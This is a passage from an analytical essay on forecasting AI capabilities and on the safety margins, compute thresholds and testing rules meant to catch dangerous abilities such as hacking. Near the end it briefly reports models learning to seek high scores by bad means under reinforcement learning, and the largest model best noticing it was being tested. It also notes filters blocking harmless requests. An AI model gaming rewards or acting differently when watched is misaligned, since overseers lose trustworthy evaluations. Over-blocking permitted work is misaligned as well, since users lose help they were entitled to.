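In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo blamed the scoring for most of these jumps. The arithmetic is the same as for an exploit with many steps. If a test accepts a 20-token answer only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right with probability $p$ passes with probability $p^{20}$:

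| Accuracy per token | Average tokens right, out of 20 | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

The strict score stays close to zero as per-token accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.80, even though the model improves greatly over that range. The score then rises by 70 points as accuracy goes from 0.90 to 0.99, a gain of fewer than two correct tokens per answer.

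Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers, and most of the jump in scores disappeared. With more test questions, they also found that small models scored very low, but above zero, under the original strict scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two kinds of scoring, one that requires an exact match and one that marks multiple-choice answers right or wrong. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough score.

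This explanation is convincing for many jumps, but the jumps can still be dangerous. An attacker gets nothing from an exploit that works except for its last step, so the strict score is often the right measure of danger even when partial credit is better for forecasting. The explanation also may not cover every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that models stayed at chance on some tasks until they could predict text well enough, even with gradual scores.

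The bigger limitation is that a smooth curve can't help forecast an unplanned ability unless someone is measuring that ability. Claude's ability to name authors may well have improved steadily for years, but nobody was measuring it, so to Piper it seemed to have appeared within a week.

### Predicting from weaker models and other tests

Further training may bring out an ability early, before it is visible in today's models. Snell, Wallace and colleagues used this idea in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). They took models that could only guess at a task and trained them on examples of it. With more examples, the jump from guessing to better performance appeared in weaker models. By measuring how far the jump moved with different amounts of data, they could estimate how capable a model would have to be to make it without task-specific training.

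They tried this on four standard benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute (the total number of calculations in training) would have the ability. This gives useful but short advance warning. The method also needs training examples for the task, so someone must already suspect the ability.

Other researchers use a model's general ability to predict its score on a particular test. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied about 100 public models and found that a single number for each model explained nearly 80% of the variation in their benchmark scores. With a few such numbers, they could predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from its scores on simpler tests and the results of weaker models.

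*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts models and benchmarks on one scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $a_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Forecasters extend the trend in $C_m$ and use it to calculate the future score.

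This works well for a benchmark that models have begun to solve. If every model scores zero, the data show only that $D_b$ is high, not how high, and an ability without a benchmark has no $D_b$. In either case, the forecaster can say that the next model will be more capable in general, but not that it will start to identify anonymous writers.

### Predicting rare behavior from small samples

A company may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated what the larger number would bring out. For each test request, they measured the probability $p$ that the model would do some unwanted thing, such as giving dangerous chemical instructions. They then converted it to

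$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The highest value of $\psi$ among $n$ requests tends to rise linearly with $\log n$, so researchers can fit a line to the results of a small test and extend it to larger $n$.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behavior, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 1,000 chance. These chances are one in 10^5 and one in 10^3, so the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 0.6. If the line holds, every further tenfold increase in requests shrinks it by the same factor. The worst of a million requests would then have an exponent of about 0.65, which is a 22% chance of producing a behavior that looked negligible in the test.

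In their experiments, such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as in the test. The rule of three over $n$ offers less, because it only puts an upper limit on the average failure rate and doesn't cover the single worst request. But the larger sample has to contain the same kinds of request as the test. A test of bare instructions in strange Unicode encodings would not have predicted the effect of adding "decipher". The researchers also have to specify the behavior before they can measure its probability.

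### How the forecasts of 2025 turned out

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* published forecasts for January 2026 that anyone can now check. It compares six forecasting methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly, either from a model's release date or from its training compute. The other four first predict a general measure of ability from the date or the compute, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The general measure is either the main statistical factor behind many benchmark scores or a rating based on people's comparisons of chatbot answers.

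After testing the methods on past models, the researchers chose the one that goes from release date to chatbot rating to benchmark score. They made one forecast for agents with little elicitation and another for the best agents:

| Benchmark | Forecast, little elicitation | Forecast, best agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% | 80.9%, the best published score in early 2026 |
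| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% | Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used, in every attempt, in April 2026 |

The software forecast was a little too high, but it was better than it looks. OpenAI found flawed tasks in the test, so even a perfect programmer might score only about 84%, and forecasters could not have predicted that limit from trends in ability.

The hacking forecast was much too low. Anthropic left five of Cybench's 40 challenges out of its test, but Mythos Preview would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed all five. Three extra months of progress explain some of the difference. The researchers had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

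Even a perfect forecast of Cybench scores would not have predicted working browser attacks, because the test doesn't require them. Anthropic's staff came closer in March 2026, when they expected models to catch up at exploiting flaws before long, but they gave no date.

AISI's estimates for longer hacking tasks were also too low. Its first doubling time implied that time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.5 between November 2025 and April 2026, while the revised one implies a factor of 2.1. That error is tolerable over five months, but over two years the first rate gives eightfold growth and the second almost 35-fold.

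Trends in general ability have also shifted. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, around when companies began to train models to reason. Forecasters who extended the earlier trend would have underestimated progress by more each month. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers fitted several curves to past data, checked which best predicted later results, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures.

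The combined trend may also hide differences between companies. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025. If so, each company may have sped up when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and a forecaster could have watched for that change. But this explanation came after the fact, and two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

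Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year on the company's own index of general ability, so it came about five months early. That error is small for a technology forecast, but the public still had almost no warning about exploits, because general ability doesn't translate into particular abilities at a fixed rate.

### Loss as an early warning

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies should track and compare a more basic measure, their models' pretraining loss. It measures how badly, on average, a model predicts each token of text it hasn't seen. (Perplexity is the same measure on another scale.) Loss has no maximum score for models to cluster near, and companies can measure it before any later training. It is also attractive for tracking unplanned abilities because nobody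 has to choose which skills to test.

OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic followed in December. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. These are the figures he compared, as given by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). AECI is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

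| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on capability, but the two models have almost the same loss, because reinforcement learning produced most of the gain. A limit on loss between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

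The two companies' losses are not comparable. They come from different texts, and Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts words into more pieces, which lowers the loss per token. The comparison of capability scores is also a little uneven, because Anthropic tested its own models with its best settings and OpenAI's with public ones (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

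Pretraining loss is hard to forecast too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. The next models would reach 0.70 in about ten weeks at the recent rate, or in about a year and a half at the old rate.

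The break may be partly an artifact. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that this could have affected the shape of the curve. Loss on code is also an odd basis for predicting abilities unrelated to code, such as recognising a novelist.

Even with an accurate forecast of loss, researchers would not know which abilities a model will have at that loss. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear next and adds that "we may not be testing for them today". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, complained that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a little unfair to people who predicted better programming or mathematics, but it is true of most abilities that users found by accident.

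### Compute and the law

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, a simpler measure than loss. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$. A company can calculate training compute before it starts training, and the figure doesn't depend on how well testers bring out the finished model's abilities.

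Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) undermines this approach. He writes that better training methods have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and outside estimates of that figure had typically been too high. Four days earlier, when David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, was arguing about thresholds, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) associated leading models with about $10^{27}$ operations.

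The statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may still have exceeded the threshold (reply to backslashN, 2026, in *backslashN's Shortform*). The figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic isn't leaving out a large later stage of training. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for producing training data, but the size of a single training run is no longer a useful guide.

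A fixed threshold covers less each year as methods improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less compute every year. If it takes $C_0$ today, then after $t$ years it takes

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 6^{-t}$$

If the computation needed for a capability falls sixfold each year, one that needs $10^{26}$ operations now would need about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ in a year and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ in two. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the legal threshold to $10^{25}$ operations. At this rate, that tenfold cut would offset $\ln 10 / \ln 6 \approx 1.3$ years of progress, so legislators would have to repeat it about every 15 months to keep up.

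The sixfold figure is uncertain. It relies on outside estimates of training compute, and if these have become more exaggerated over time, the true rate is higher. On the other side, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that common estimates of training efficiency are misleading because they mix up different kinds of improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so a developer with little compute may benefit less than the average suggests.

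A lower compute threshold would cover more companies, and Sacks objects that the cost would fall on smaller developers and give rich laboratories an advantage. This worry is reasonable if the rule uses compute alone. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by using compute only to decide who must run a cheap first test, and imposing expensive duties only on models that do well on it. But the first test would have the same weaknesses as any other test, including poor elicitation.

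### What safety rules ask of testers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it, and each also has its own framework. These documents differ in how much effort they require, how much room they leave for error, when they call for new tests, and whether anyone has to look for abilities that are not on a list:

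| Rules | Elicitation | Margin for error | Testing again | Open-ended search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (2025) | State-of-the-art, at least as good as realistic misusers could manage | Required, without a number | At set trigger points; reports on the most capable models at least every six months | Required, for each risk under assessment |
| Anthropic (versions from 2023 to 2026) | As good as realistic attackers could manage, including further training | Sixfold in 2023; no fixed number now | Risk reports every three to six months | No specific requirement |
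| OpenAI (2025) | Best available tools and settings, with refusals removed | Results count as a lower bound | When a model or its use changes significantly | No specific requirement |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Appropriate tools and other aids | Alerts below the dangerous level | Before a model is likely to cross the level | No specific requirement |

The EU Code sets the most demanding standard for effort in testing. It tells companies to minimise the risk of missing abilities, and suggests more computing time, better tools, prompt engineering and further training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similarly detailed but reserves further training mainly for models that users will be able to train themselves, such as those with public weights. That seems reasonable for judging what users could do through OpenAI's products. It is riskier for judging everything the model can do, since training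 recovered locked abilities that prompting had missed, and someone could steal the weights and train the model further.

"State-of-the-art" is also a rather vague standard that changes over time. METR spent four weeks of an engineer's time on one benchmark, and the results were still improving. None of these rules states how many weeks are enough, and a company under pressure to release a model has an incentive to decide it has done enough.

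The Code handles safety margins better than the companies do, at least on paper. It requires a margin that accounts for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The last requirement is unusual and useful. A company that had tested models for hacking ability in early 2026 would have to ask why its earlier tests had given so little warning, and widen its margin if it had no good answer.

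Only early frameworks gave the margin as a number. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic aimed to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts both more computing and better methods. It set its warning tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training.

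These margins look small now. By Epoch AI's estimate, better methods alone use up a sixfold margin in a year, and a model that arrives seven months ahead of trend uses up more than half of it at once. Better elicitation can also use up the margin without a new model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated that most of the post-training techniques they surveyed improved models as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase.

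Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause and relies on regular risk reports instead. These reports can include evidence that a fixed multiple doesn't reflect, such as how quickly elicitation is improving. The company also decides how much uncertainty is acceptable, and outsiders can't easily check whether it has left any margin at all.

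OpenAI's framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, which agrees with the evidence. But it doesn't turn this into a rule, such as assuming the true score is ten points higher. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are closer to a real margin, because they are meant to trigger before a model reaches the dangerous level, and the company can lower them if progress speeds up. Here again, the company decides the size of the buffer.

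### Looking for abilities that are not on a list

The companies' frameworks mostly start from a list of dangers. According to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, such as helping people with basic training to create biological weapons. This makes sense because a tester needs a question and a way to grade the answer, but it means the frameworks set no threshold for an ability nobody expected.

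Lists can lag behind even well-known dangers. In 2025, Anthropic's policy set no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks, though the company tested for them extensively. Its decision in April 2026 to withhold Mythos Preview from the public therefore rested more on judgement than on a threshold set beforehand. A policy is supposed to help when a company's judgement is less cautious than it was in this case.

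The EU Code is the exception because it requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior and emergent properties as part of assessing each risk. A tester examining the risk of cyberattacks would have to explore what the model can do beyond the benchmark. It is less clear whether this would reveal an ability like author naming, since a loss of anonymity doesn't fit neatly under any of the dangers the Code puts first. A rule also can't easily specify how long to search for something unknown, or when an unsuccessful search counts as evidence that there is nothing to find.

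Outside evaluators could widen the search for these abilities. According to 机器之心, Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to having independent evaluators inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. They could test unreleased models. Kaplan also discusses a waiting period after training, before a company uses a new model for its own AI research. This would give evaluators some days to test the model, though METR's experiment took closer to four weeks.

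### The price of a margin

Wide margins can restrict models that aren't dangerous. If the current trend would reach the dangerous level of ability in a year, a sixfold margin starts strict safeguards now, a year before they are needed. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter protections against biological weapons to Claude Opus 4. It hadn't shown that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule out the danger. That was probably the right decision, but a company that does the same for every uncertain ability will often restrict harmless models.

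Safeguards that respond to uncertainty about a model also block harmless requests. If a filter wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless requests, and one request in a million is a real attempt to cause harm, it will stop about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, even if it catches every real attempt. Such safeguards can also make the model harder to study. Anthropic's filters stopped Sweigart's harmless message in ROT13 and kept several models out of *Base64Bench*.

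Delay also carries risks when an ability helps defenders as well as attackers. If a company withholds a strong model from everyone, software flaws go unrepaired, and attackers may get an equally good model from somewhere else. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was an attempt to avoid this, but it let one company choose who could defend themselves first. A company that pauses also loses time to its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on November 30, 2026, that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

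A safety margin based on the wrong measure can encourage worse ways of developing models. Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining loss would lead companies to use smaller pretrained models with more intense reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to seek high scores by bad means. Among four Claude models that went through later training together, the larger ones misbehaved less in Anthropic's audits, with scores of 3.19 for the smallest and 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is weak, as he admits, because the largest model was also the best at noticing that it was being tested.

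A narrow margin does no harm until a test misses something important, and then the harm may be very large and impossible to reverse. A company can withdraw a model it serves through its own website, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. So it would make sense to require a much wider margin before a public release of weights than before a limited release to known customers. A much wider margin would also make sense for an ability such as help with biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic, than for author naming, where the harm is real but spread over many smaller cases.

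Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an evidence dilemma in which acting early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to harm. They defend SB 53 as a way to get better evidence, because it makes companies publish their methods and lets the government check them. For missed abilities, the most useful evidence would be a public record comparing each company's forecasts and test results with what people later got the same model to do. Regulators could then set margins based on the size of past errors, much as engineers do for the strength of bridges. Regulators now have only a few forecasts they can check, and the one for hacking, where they most needed a good forecast, was much too low.
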